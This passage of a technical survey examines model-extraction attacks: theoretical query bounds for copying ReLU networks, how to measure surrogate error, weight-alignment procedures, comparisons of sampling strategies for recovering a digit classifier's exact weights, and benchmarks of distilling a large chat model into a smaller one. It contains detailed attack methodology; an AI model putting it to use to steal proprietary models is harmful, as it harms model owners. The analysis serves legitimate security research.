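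$$m \ge \left(\frac{\Omega}{32\,d\,\varepsilon}\right)^{d}, \qquad \Omega = \frac{c^{L}(3d)^{L-1}}{48}.$$

$\Omega$ grows with depth and width because each added layer can multiply the slope, allowing narrower spikes. For 15 inputs, seven layers, weights up to 2 and $\varepsilon = 1/1024$, the formula gives about $10^{160}$ queries. Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound with the same dependence on $\varepsilon$. In 15 dimensions, halving the guaranteed error therefore multiplies both bounds by $2^{15}$, or 32,768.

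Learning the same networks to a small root-mean-square error takes far fewer queries. The number grows only polynomially with $d$, because a narrow spike hardly affects the average. This bound doesn't count computing time, and the training it assumes may be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues cite a less encouraging result by Das and colleagues for deep networks with random weights. A family of learning algorithms that, in their view, covers most training methods needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth, even to match such networks on average.

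The figure of $10^{160}$ assumes an error that is tiny relative to the networks' outputs. Networks in that class can return values above $10^{13}$, so an error of 1/1024 is less than one part in $10^{16}$ of the largest. For an error of a hundred-thousandth of that maximum, the formula gives less than one query, so it sets no meaningful minimum. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential growth may only be visible at very small $\varepsilon$.

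#### Do trained networks hide spikes?

A bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns the worst network in the class. It says that every query strategy fails on some network, which may be one that no ordinary training run would produce. Berner and colleagues leave open whether such failures are typical. This is why the theorem doesn't conflict with successful attacks, which have to make assumptions that exclude hidden spikes. Carlini and colleagues copied a trained digit classifier with 784 inputs and about 100,000 parameters to high precision, using roughly three million queries. (It has only two layers of weights, so this form of the theorem doesn't cover it anyway.)

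Berner and colleagues show a gap between average and worst-case error in practice. They trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy one-dimensional function and got a mean error of 0.0028 but a maximum of 0.19, almost 70 times as large. They also ran 8,640 experiments in which one network learned from another, with one or three inputs and between 100 and 100,000 samples. In the hardest one-dimensional case with 100 samples, the maximum error was 0.0027 and the mean 0.00024. Spikes in the target between the samples caused this gap.

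This is evidence that the gap is more than a theoretical possibility, but those targets had random rather than trained weights, and the samples were also random. The experiments therefore don't show how often trained classifiers have such spikes, or how well an attacker would find them by choosing queries cleverly.

It is also unclear whether better fitting would close the gap. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks fitted by least squares, with outputs and weights bounded to prevent them from fitting noise with ever steeper wiggles. Under its conditions, the root-mean-square error can fall at the best possible rate, $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ for $n$ examples and smoothness $\alpha$, while the maximum error falls no faster than $n^{-1/(d+1)}$. At these rates, with $d = \alpha = 10$, halving the average error takes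 eight times as many examples, while halving the maximum error takes about 2,000 times as many.

*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) shows that, once the query points are fixed, any function in the class that fits all the answers has a worst-case error at most twice the best possible. If a surrogate belongs to the class and already fits the answers, a better training method can therefore improve its worst-case guarantee by at most a factor of two. Any further improvement has to come from choosing different query points. This limit doesn't apply to the score on a particular target, where training can matter much more.

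The theorem also depends on ReLU units, which can make a function exactly flat outside a spike. Networks built from tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, can't do this. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) shows that for tanh networks with $P$ parameters, almost any $2P+1$ points are enough to control the maximum difference between two such networks, provided their parameters come from a bounded set that excludes certain degenerate cases. For 100,000 parameters, that is about 200,000 points, however many inputs the networks have.

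The maximum difference may be much larger than the differences at the sampled points, by a factor that depends on the points and the set of parameters. For example, a tanh network can have a near-spike that affects its output only slightly elsewhere, and an attacker would need extremely precise answers to detect those effects.

### Errors in parameters

With $P$ parameters $\theta_i$ in the target and $\hat\theta_i$ in the surrogate, the two parameter errors are

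$$E_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big|\theta_i - \hat\theta_i\big|, \qquad E_{\text{max}} = \max_i\,\big|\theta_i - \hat\theta_i\big|.$$

For some models, parameter errors are closely tied to output errors. *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026) studies polynomials whose inputs are all $+1$ or $-1$. Their root-mean-square output error equals the square root of the summed squared coefficient errors. The maximum output error can be as large as the sum of the absolute coefficient errors. If 100 coefficients are each 0.01 too high, the root-mean-square output error is 0.1, but the output is wrong by 1 when every input is $+1$.

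Neural networks have no such exact relation. Two networks with close enough parameters are guaranteed to have close outputs on a bounded domain, but Berner and colleagues point out that networks with similar outputs may have very different parameters.

Part of the reason is that units can be reordered and rescaled, as described earlier. Suppose a target has two hidden units with incoming weights 5 and 1, and the surrogate has the same units in the opposite order. A direct comparison gives $E_{\text{max}}$ of at least 4, even though the copy is perfect. Rescaling causes the same problem, so the experimenter has to align the networks before comparing their parameters.

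Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, who recover a target's weights by training surrogates with the same architecture, do this in a few steps:

1. Rescale each hidden unit so that its incoming weights, taken as a vector, have length 1, and multiply its outgoing weights by the original length.
2. For tanh networks, skip the rescaling. Flip signs instead where necessary, because reversing all of a unit's incoming and outgoing signs leaves the function unchanged.
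3. Find the two most similar units in corresponding layers of the two networks, pair them, and repeat with the remaining units.
4. Reorder the surrogate's units to match, together with their outgoing weights, and go on to the next layer.

Finding the best order exactly is NP-hard, so the pairing is approximate. It worked better than sorting each network's units by size, which can give inconsistent orders when two networks are close but not identical.

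Carlini and colleagues align networks similarly, then use the remaining differences to calculate an upper bound on the output error. They work layer by layer from the input, calculating how large the error could have become. This gives the guarantee that testing can't provide, but only if the evaluator has the target's weights. The bound is also loose. For small networks, they can replace it with an optimisation method that finds the maximum error to within $10^{-10}$, though its running time grows exponentially.

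In their results for a network with 40 inputs and three hidden layers, the error was at most $2^{-31.7}$ on the billion random inputs, while the upper bound for all inputs was $2^{-23.4}$, about 300 times larger. For a network with 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 32 units, the bound was only 2.6 times larger. The bound is loose, so the true gaps may be smaller.

The ratio of parameter error to output error isn't fixed either. In the digit classifier, the largest parameter error was about 1/26 of the bound on the output error. In a small network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons each, it was about four times the bound.

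Carlini and colleagues couldn't align some surrogates' weights with the target's, even though those surrogates were within $2^{-45}$ of the target on the random inputs. They suspect that parameters can differ in ways other than reordering and rescaling and still give the same function. For example, a unit that never switches on can have almost any incoming weights. A large parameter error after a failed alignment is therefore weak evidence of a bad copy.

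### Can the maximum be manipulated?

Goldfeder and colleagues warn that rescaling can lower the mean parameter error without changing either network's function. If the weights shrink in a layer with many parameters and grow in a layer with few, the errors scale with them, so the mean falls. The researchers therefore report the mean separately for each layer, and add that the maximum "is not a gameable metric".

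That is too strong. In a network with one hidden unit, the incoming and outgoing weights might be 100 and 1 in the target and 101 and 1.01 in the surrogate. The errors are then 1.0 and 0.01, so $E_{\text{max}}$ is 1.0. Dividing the incoming weight by 10 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 10 in both networks makes both errors 0.1, which lowers $E_{\text{max}}$ to 0.1.

| | Target's weights | Surrogate's weights | Errors | $E_{\text{max}}$ |
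|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 and 1 | 101 and 1.01 | 1.0 and 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Rescaled by 10 | 10 and 10 | 10.1 and 10.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Incoming weight set to 1 | 1 and 100 | 1 and 102.01 | 0 and 2.01 | 2.01 |

The maximum has fallen to a tenth, though both networks compute the same functions as before. Their outputs at an input of 1 are 100 and 102.01 in every row. The last row follows Goldfeder and colleagues' convention, which moves the whole error into the outgoing weight.

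If two successive layers have largest errors $a$ and $b$, rescaling by $s$ changes them to $a/s$ and $bs$. The larger of the two is smallest when both equal $\sqrt{ab}$. Rescaling can therefore artificially lower the maximum error unless $a$ and $b$ are already equal.

The claim is partly true, because the mean is easier to manipulate than the maximum. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and ten outputs, and every weight has an error of 1.0 in the first layer and 0.01 in the second. Rescaling can reduce the maximum error from 1.0 to 0.1, but it can reduce the mean from 0.99 to about 0.02, because the first layer has 78 times as many weights as the second.

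There is also little reason to doubt Goldfeder and colleagues' own figures. In their two-layer ReLU experiments, the layers' mean errors differed by a factor of about eight at most. If the largest errors have a similar ratio, rescaling could have lowered the reported maximum by a factor of about three, which is a small change for errors near 0.00005. Their fixed scaling convention rules out such rescaling, and a paper that reports mean or maximum parameter error should state its convention.

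### Choosing and reporting a measure

The right measure depends on what the attacker wants to do with the surrogate. The table partly follows Jagielski and colleagues' account of attackers' goals.

| Goal | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Use the surrogate in place of the target | accuracy on the inputs it will meet |
| Predict the target's answers, including its mistakes | fidelity on those inputs |
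| Make adversarial examples | fidelity on slightly altered inputs |
| Find out whether a record was in the training data | difference in probabilities on natural inputs, including outliers |
| Guarantee the target's behaviour by studying the surrogate | upper bound on the maximum output error over a stated domain |
| Study the target's individual units | mean and maximum parameter error after alignment |

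Neither the mean nor the maximum error is enough to describe a surrogate. The mean may be low despite a serious fault, and the maximum may come from one strange input that nobody will ever send. A few quantiles, such as the median and the 99% and 99.9% quantiles, show which is more likely, but the test set has to be large enough to estimate them. With 10,000 random inputs, only about ten have errors above the 99.9% quantile, and only about ten would fall in a spike like the one above.

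The report should also break down the error by region, such as ordinary test inputs, slightly altered ones and random ones, or hardness groups like those in the previous section. For targets that return only labels, the lowest fidelity in any region is a much better worst-case measure than the maximum error, provided the experimenter chooses the regions before seeing the results and each contains enough inputs.

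When a paper reports a maximum output error, readers need to know whether it is the largest error found or a proven upper bound. An evaluator who has both networks can search for large errors by starting from many inputs and changing each one step by step to increase the difference between the networks' outputs. This usually finds larger errors than random testing, but the result is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

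Comparisons of parameter error should report the mean and maximum separately for each layer. Goldfeder and colleagues found that the mean error falls quickly during an attack, while a few parameters stay far from their true values for much longer. In the most common kind of failure, the mean fell for a while but the maximum never did. A comparison that stops early could therefore rank strategies differently depending on which measure it uses. Even at the end of Goldfeder and colleagues' attacks, one sampling strategy sometimes had the lower mean error while another had the lower maximum.

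## Seven sampling methods compared on one small network

Most of the comparisons so far measured accuracy or fidelity. In an appendix, Goldfeder and colleagues instead compared seven sampling strategies by how closely the surrogate's parameters matched the target's. Six failed, and the other recovered every parameter to within 0.00005.

The target network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. It has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 128 hidden units (neurons), and ten outputs. That makes 100,352 weights in the first layer, 1,280 in the second, and 138 biases, the constants that the units add. The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

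The attacker knows this architecture and the usual distribution of starting weights. It trains a population of surrogates of that architecture, each from different random starting weights, on all the answers collected so far. Then it adds a batch of queries and trains again. After the last round, it keeps the surrogate with the lowest loss. Goldfeder and colleagues allowed each strategy 550,000 queries, but two strategies that use existing images ran out of images before reaching that limit.

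### Images, noise and resampling

Four strategies choose inputs without looking at the surrogate:

- MNIST images: the 60,000 pictures on which the target trained.
- Expanded dataset: the same pictures plus QMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, which contain more digits, clothes and Japanese characters. The total is 260,000.
- Gaussian noise: every pixel is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
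- Uniform noise: every pixel is a random number between −1 and 1.

Two more strategies use the surrogate's loss on inputs that the target has already answered. Goldfeder and colleagues call them resampling hard regions and resampling easy regions. In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. Calculate the surrogate's loss on every input collected so far.
2. Pick the $k$ inputs with the highest loss for hard resampling, or the $k$ with the lowest loss for easy resampling.
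3. Build new inputs by taking each pixel value at random from one of those $k$ inputs.
4. Add a little Gaussian noise and query the target.

The words "hard" and "easy" come from Fang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*. Their aim was to compress a large network into a smaller one without its training data. With $f$ for the large network, $\hat f$ for the small one and $n$ outputs, they measure the gap on an input $x$ as

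$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|f_i(x) - \hat f_i(x)\big|.$$

An input is hard if its gap is relatively large. The small network trains on generated inputs for a few steps, and then the generator changes to produce inputs with larger gaps. These two steps have to alternate throughout training, because an input stops being hard once the small network has learned it.

Fang and colleagues adjust the generator using gradients calculated through both networks, including the large one. An attacker can't do that with a hidden target, so Truong and colleagues used extra queries to estimate those gradients. Goldfeder and colleagues' resampling avoids these extra queries, but it only mixes the pixels of old inputs instead of searching for new ones with a large gap.

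### Finding inputs on which surrogates disagree

The seventh strategy, committee disagreement, looks for inputs on which the surrogates in the population give different outputs. Suppose a million candidate networks all fit the answers so far. If half of them predict one answer to a new input and half predict another, the target's answer rules out 500,000 candidates. Twenty such queries would leave about one. Finding a query that splits all the candidates evenly is too hard in practice, so the attacker uses the surrogates as a small sample of them.

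For two output vectors $u$ and $v$, the disagreement is

$$d(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{u_i}{\lVert u\rVert_1} - \frac{v_i}{\lVert v\rVert_1}\right|,$$

where $\lVert u\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $u$'s entries. For a population of $p$ surrogates, the attacker averages this over all pairs:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{p^2}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} d\big(\hat f_i(x), \hat f_j(x)\big).$$

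The attacker starts with random inputs, keeps the surrogates' weights fixed and changes the inputs step by step in the direction that increases $D$. This uses no queries, because $D$ depends only on the surrogates. The attacker queries the target only on the finished inputs.

Dividing by $\lVert u\rVert_1$ was essential. Without it, the search found inputs that made all the outputs larger, and the surrogates learned nothing useful. For example, outputs of (3, 1) and (1, 3) are 4 apart, while outputs of (30, 10) and (10, 30) are 40 apart, though the surrogates disagree in the same way. After the division, the distance is 1 in both cases. The drawback is that the measure misses disagreements that are only in size, so it gives zero for (1, 1) and (2, 2).

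Goldfeder and colleagues call the resampling strategy "hard", but committee disagreement is closer to Fang and colleagues' method. It adapts that method's gradient search for informative inputs, using the gap between surrogates instead of the gap between target and surrogate. The table below therefore doesn't test Fang and colleagues' own kind of hard sampling.

### One success and a reversed ranking

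| Sampling strategy | Queries | Largest error | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images | 60,000 | 1.06 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Expanded dataset | 260,000 | 1.35 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Gaussian noise | 550,000 | 3.4 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Uniform noise | 550,000 | 3.2 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Resampling easy regions | 550,000 | 3.3 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Resampling hard regions | 550,000 | 3.2 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
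| Committee disagreement | 550,000 | 0.000044 | 0.0000035 | 0.0000079 |

Committee disagreement performed best on every measure. Its largest error was more than 70,000 times smaller than any other strategy's at the same budget. Hard resampling did no better than easy resampling or plain noise. With 550,000 queries, hard resampling had the highest mean errors of the four unsuccessful strategies.

The six unsuccessful strategies rank in nearly opposite orders by maximum error and by mean error. MNIST images have the lowest maximum error and the highest mean error, while Gaussian noise has the reverse. The rank correlation between the maximum error and the first layer's mean error is about −0.9, where −1 would be an exact reversal.

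Most of this reversal comes from the two image datasets, which also had smaller budgets. We therefore can't tell from the table whether their mean errors are higher because of what the pictures contain or because there were fewer of them. Running Gaussian noise with only 60,000 queries would help to separate these explanations. The other four datasets have largest errors between 3.2 and 3.4, a range too narrow to rank them confidently.

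The content of the pictures probably matters too. If a pixel near the edge is black in every picture, no number of pictures will reveal the weights attached to it.

With the inputs in the successful row, ordinary training from random starts recovered the weights, at least for this small network. This also weakens the conclusion Jagielski and colleagues drew from their experiment with pictures of clothes, that randomness in training prevents a trained surrogate from matching its target exactly. They queried the target with its own training images, a strategy that failed here too.

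### How a lost neuron disappears in the mean

A surrogate can have a low mean error even if one of its neurons is completely wrong. Suppose 127 of the 128 hidden neurons are perfect, and the remaining one is wrong by 0.5 on each of its 784 incoming weights. The mean error of the first layer is then

$$\frac{784 \times 0.5}{128 \times 784} = \frac{0.5}{128} \approx 0.004.$$

That is the table's figure for Gaussian noise, but the largest error is 0.5. The mean would be even smaller in a wider layer.

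This only illustrates the arithmetic. Under Goldfeder and colleagues' scaling convention, each neuron's incoming weights form a vector of length 1, so two such vectors can be at most 2 apart. An error of 0.5 on all 784 weights would put them 14 apart. If the table follows this convention, an error of 3.4 can't belong to a first-layer weight for the same reason, so it must belong to a second-layer weight or a bias. A bias is plausible, since Goldfeder and colleagues found that bias errors shrink much more slowly than weight errors.

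Under this convention, two neurons with unrelated random weights differ by about 0.04 per weight on average. The mean of 0.035 for MNIST images is nearly that large, so the surrogate had probably recovered very little of the first layer. With Gaussian noise, it seems to have recovered most of the layer but got a few parameters badly wrong.

### Does the committee deserve the credit?

The table has one row per strategy and does not show how much results vary between random seeds. Goldfeder and colleagues write that their method succeeded in at least two thirds of runs in every experiment they present, so up to a third may have failed. The other strategies need success rates too, because a strategy that works half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row.

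The noise strategies may also have failed because their surrogates got stuck during training, even though the answers contained enough information. Their low mean errors and high maximum errors match the committee method's most common kind of failure, described earlier.

More surrogates would then give the attacker more chances. Goldfeder and colleagues observed that usually only part of the population converges, while the rest get stuck. They don't say how many surrogates were in the committee, or whether they trained as many for the other strategies. They also don't report computing times. Committee disagreement needs a gradient search for every batch of queries, and an attacker who uses noise could spend that time training more surrogates.

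The comparison used a single architecture, so the ranking of the seven strategies may not hold for others. There is stronger evidence that the committee method itself works, because Goldfeder and colleagues also tested it on targets that differed in training length, training algorithm and dataset. It recovered the parameters in all 17 of these set-ups, each with 128 hidden units, and needed no more than 550,000 queries in 12 of them. A target trained for 5,000 epochs took 1.65 million queries.

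They also recovered networks with up to seven layers, but sometimes failed when the layers narrowed too quickly or too slowly. They didn't test the other strategies on any of these networks.

### Was "hard" really hard?

The first of two problems with the comparison of hard and easy resampling is that it measures difficulty on inputs the surrogate has already trained on. A high loss on those inputs may only mean that the surrogate needs more training, which takes no new queries, and a low loss doesn't show that the surrogate is right about other inputs. Disagreement avoids this problem because it selects inputs that haven't been sent to the target.

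The second problem is the recombination step. If an attacker mixes two images by taking each pixel from one or the other at random, the squared distance from the new image to each original is, on average, half the squared distance between the originals. The new image is therefore about 71% as far from each original as they are from each other. An image mixed from 100 originals is about as far from any of them as they typically are from one another. Unless the high-loss inputs were already close together, the new inputs fall outside the region where the surrogate did badly.

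If the first inputs were random noise, the effect is even stronger. Each pixel in a noise image is independent of the others, so mixing pixels from several noise images produces something very close to fresh noise. Hard resampling, easy resampling and random noise would then be nearly the same strategy, which would explain their similar results. The experiment therefore shows that this way of resampling didn't help, but it is weak evidence about hard and easy regions in general.

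### The comparison with earlier attacks

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that their attack needs fewer queries than earlier attacks on a network of this size. They compare it with Jagielski and colleagues' attack and with the one in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, which works out the weights from the inputs where ReLU units switch on or off.

| Attack | Queries | Numbers per answer | Total numbers | Precision | Largest parameter error |
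|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfeder and colleagues | 825,000 | 10 | 8.25 million | 32-bit | 0.000054 |
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | 2.9 million | 1 | 2.9 million | 64-bit | 0.0000000014 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 1 | 1.2 million | 64-bit | 0.28 |

The committee attack used fewer than a third as many queries as the cryptanalytic attack but received almost three times as many numbers, because its target had ten outputs and the other target had one. Its numbers were less precise, but they still totaled more raw bits, 264 million against 186 million. Another table in Goldfeder and colleagues' paper gives 550,000 queries for the same error, which would make 5.5 million numbers and 176 million bits, slightly fewer bits than the cryptanalytic attack received.

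Extra outputs can help the cryptanalytic approach too. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Scalar Probes* on networks with 784 inputs and 8 or 32 hidden neurons. Like the earlier attacks, theirs measures the change in slope at a neuron's switching point, but for every output at once. This takes 785 queries on each side of the point, or 1,570 total. With 32-bit numbers and the same queries, combining all the outputs instead of using one made the error in the direction of the recovered weights 13 to 18 times smaller.

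At that rate, 128 neurons would take about 201,000 queries, plus those needed to find the switching points. This figure is extrapolated from smaller networks, but it suggests the committee's advantage in queries could disappear if both attacks received ten outputs.

The difference in precision favours Goldfeder and colleagues. When Abad and colleagues ran the original cryptanalytic method with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers, its typical largest error rose from about 0.0000000001 to between 0.004 and 0.0075. The committee attack's error of 0.000054 is much lower, though the two experiments differ in other ways. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) also notes that the fast cryptanalytic attacks rely on high precision, typically 64-bit, and work only on fairly small or simple networks.

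The type of hidden unit also differed. Goldfeder and colleagues chose leaky ReLUs because their method struggled with plain ones, which can get stuck at zero. This choice can matter enormously, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, found with a different attack. In eight runs on their largest artificial network, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons of the deepest hidden layer with leaky ReLUs and none with plain ones. (Their attack had help from inside the target, so it isn't a realistic theft.)

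Goldfeder and colleagues took the cryptanalytic attack's figures from the original paper because the attack's code crashed on a network of this size. The comparison is useful as a rough guide, but it doesn't establish which attack needs fewer queries under equal conditions.

### Exact recovery without a committee

A later experiment shows that methods other than committee disagreement can also choose inputs for exact recovery. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025), Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons and about 407,000 parameters. They used a method from *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), which trains surrogates with more hidden neurons than the target (here four times as many) and then merges the duplicate neurons.

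Beiser and colleagues started from the target's 60,000 training images and tried making more by rotating them, combining nine at a time into patchworks, or adding one of two kinds of noise. Zero-mean noise changes each pixel by a random amount between −1 and 1. One-sided noise makes two copies of each image, raising every pixel by a random amount between 0 and 1 in one copy and lowering every pixel in the other.

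The table gives the cosine distance between each target neuron's incoming weights and the recovered ones. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

| Inputs | Queries | Mean distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images only | 60,000 | 0.715 | 0.903 |
| Patchworks with zero-mean noise | 180,000 | 0.324 | 0.876 |
| Rotated images | 180,000 | 0.0175 | 0.870 |
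| Patchworks | 180,000 | 0.0053 | 0.577 |
| Patchworks with one-sided noise | 180,000 | 0.0000097 | 0.00020 |
| MNIST images with one-sided noise | 180,000 | 0.000000025 | 0.00000033 |

One-sided noise recovered all 512 neurons with fewer than 0.5 queries per parameter, while Goldfeder and colleagues' committee used more than five. Beiser and colleagues had real training images and wider surrogates, and their target had smooth units instead of leaky ReLUs, so this experiment isn't a replication of theirs. The result does show that a fixed rule can find inputs good enough for exact recovery without a surrogate to guide it.

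Beiser and colleagues' explanation is that good inputs have to make the hidden neurons react. A neuron adds up all 784 pixels, each multiplied by a weight. Zero-mean noise pushes this sum up at some pixels and down at others, so much of the effect cancels out. One-sided noise moves all the pixels in the same direction and usually changes the sum more. The neuron is then more likely to pass through the bend in its response, where the output reveals the most about its weights. This may partly explain why random noise failed in Goldfeder and colleagues' experiment.

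A surrogate's loss on its own training inputs is a poor guide to whether the recovery succeeded. Surrogates trained only on MNIST images had a loss of about 0.0001 on those images but about 5 on pictures of clothes, and the recovery failed.

The lost-neuron effect appears in the row for rotated images. The mean distance is only 0.0175, which adds up to about 9 over 512 neurons. No single neuron is off by more than 0.87, so at least eleven must be wrong to some degree. However, the five sets of 180,000 queries rank in the same order by mean and by largest distance, so the reversed ranking in Goldfeder and colleagues' table is not a general rule. Their unequal budgets may have helped to produce it.

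The best inputs also depended on the attacker's data. When both the target and the attacker had only 5,000 MNIST images, one-sided noise recovered targets with up to 256 neurons but failed at 512. Adding one-sided noise to patchworks recovered the 512-neuron target as well.

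## Equal budgets when the target is a language model

A classifier's answers are all the same size, but a language model's answer can be anything from one word to several pages. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, so an answer of 1,900 tokens could carry over 31,000 bits, compared with 3.3 for a label with ten classes. Real text is predictable and carries much less, but a long answer usually still gives the surrogate more to learn from than a short one.

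A language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt may get a different answer next time. If the target gives a certain answer one time in ten, the attacker has a 10% chance of seeing it in one try and a 65% chance in ten. Randomness also makes a simple count of matching answers a poor measure of fidelity. If the target answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, even an exact copy agrees with it on only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of tries.

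### Prompts, samples, tokens and money

An attacker's budget could be measured in distinct prompts, samples (every answer, including repeats), tokens or money. In the three hypothetical attacks below, the attacker pays \$2 per million tokens sent and \$10 per million tokens returned.

| | A: short answers | B: long answers | C: repeated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
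| Samples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens sent | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens returned | 100,000 | 1,900,000 | 100,000 |
| Total tokens | 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost | \$1.20 | \$19.20 | \$1.20 |

A and B use the same number of prompts, but B uses ten times as many tokens and costs 16 times as much. A uses ten times as many prompts as C but is otherwise the same. A paper could truthfully report 1,000 queries for each of the three.

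Matching tokens instead would create a different imbalance, because A could send 10,000 prompts while B sent 1,000. As with classifiers, the best unit depends on what limits the attacker. On a specialised subject, that may be the supply of good prompts. Researchers can match one unit and report the others.

### Six methods at a common budget

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) matched the number of prompts. Their target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter chat model, and every surrogate began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family.

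The prompt list contains 100,000 prompts in a fixed order, 80% from conversations with chatbots and the rest from public question sets. At a budget of 1,000, four of the six methods receive the first 1,000 prompts on this list. Each smaller set is contained in the larger ones, so increasing the budget adds prompts without replacing any.

The other two methods build their own queries. Model Leeching puts prompts from the pool into its own templates. QEDKS starts from three prompts. At a budget of 1,000, it generates 498 more from templates and adds 499 follow-up questions, which count toward the budget.

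The target always chose the most likely next token, which removes the randomness, and stopped after 1,536 tokens at most. The four methods with shared prompts also shared one set of answers. Liu and colleagues trained a new surrogate for each method and budget, and scored it in three ways:

- Capability is the average accuracy on six public tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.
- Behavioural fidelity compares the surrogate's and the target's answers to 3,000 other prompts, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and the scale can go below zero.
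- Output quality is the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same answer. Lower is better.

These are the results at 1,000 queries.

| Method | How the surrogate learns | Capability | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | imitates the target's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| SODA | continues from SeqKD, learning to prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
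| Model Leeching | imitates only the answer text extracted from each response | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | imitates the target's answers | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | compares the target's answers with its own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | trains against a network that tells its answers from the target's | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

The top three methods are practically tied on capability. SODA's lead over SeqKD is smaller than the effect of one question on the smallest of the six tests. But Model Leeching has far lower fidelity than the other two, probably because its surrogate never sees the target's full responses. The ranking also varies between tests. GAD has the lowest average capability but the highest score on school mathematics.

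Liu and colleagues tested four of the methods at other budgets too.

| Method | Capability at 100 queries | At 1,000 | At 10,000 | Fidelity at 100 queries | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
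| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Model Leeching has the highest capability at 100 queries and the lowest at 10,000. Increasing the budget a hundredfold made most of the surrogates worse. SeqKD's repetition rose from 0.12 to 0.46, so nearly half of its four-token sequences were repeats. Its capability hardly changed, perhaps because five of the six tests only compare the probabilities the surrogate gives to the listed options and don't require it to write anything.

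More answers can't really harm an attacker, who can ignore them. The decline must come from how Liu and colleagues trained the surrogates on those answers. They did not tune the training separately for each budget.

### What the benchmark leaves unmatched

The methods also differ in training, because Liu and colleagues deliberately kept each method's own procedure. At 1,000 queries, SeqKD updates its surrogate's weights about 31 times. QEDKS and Model Leeching each make about 125 updates, with a learning rate (which scales the size of each update) ten times as high. SODA trains for longer than SeqKD because it starts where SeqKD's training ends.

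The comparison therefore can't show which prompts are best. The four methods that share prompts differ only in training, and the two that build their own queries differ from SeqKD in both prompts and training. Training SeqKD's surrogate on QEDKS's prompts, and QEDKS's surrogate on SeqKD's prompts, would separate the two effects.

The results also lack a row for a surrogate before any queries. At a budget of 100, SeqKD's surrogate gets only about three updates, so its scores are probably close to those of the untouched model. The four fidelities at that budget lie between 0.337 and 0.350, and most of that fidelity was probably present before training.

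The number of tokens each method receives isn't matched either. The limit of 1,536 tokens per answer prevents extreme cases, but two methods with 1,000 prompts each can still receive very different amounts of text. Each result also appears to come from a single run, and Liu and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive.

The attacker's data differs between methods too. Almost 9% of the shared pool comes from the training portions of five of the six test sets, which may give the methods that use the pool an advantage on capability. Some methods are also easier to detect. In a separate test with different models, two of three detectors flagged every batch of QEDKS's queries but at most one in 20 batches of SeqKD's.

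### New prompts or another try

Training one model on another's answers is also called distillation, and AI companies call it a distillation attack when someone does it without permission. Some defences alter the target's answers to make them less useful for training. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim about such a defence means little unless researchers state the attacker's query budget $Q$, which counts every request, and data budget $D$, which counts the distinct prompts available.

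In their tests, $D$ was 5,231 school mathematics problems. They first set $Q$ to 5,231 as well, so each repeat used a query that could have gone to a new problem. One strategy used each problem once. The others repeated a problem when the target's answer was wrong, up to one, two or three times.

If the target is right 70% of the time and the attacker repeats each failed query once, each problem takes 1.3 queries on average, and the budget covers about 4,020 problems instead of 5,231. With up to two repeats, it covers about 3,760, assuming that every try has the same chance of success. The real number would be lower, because the target usually fails again on hard problems.

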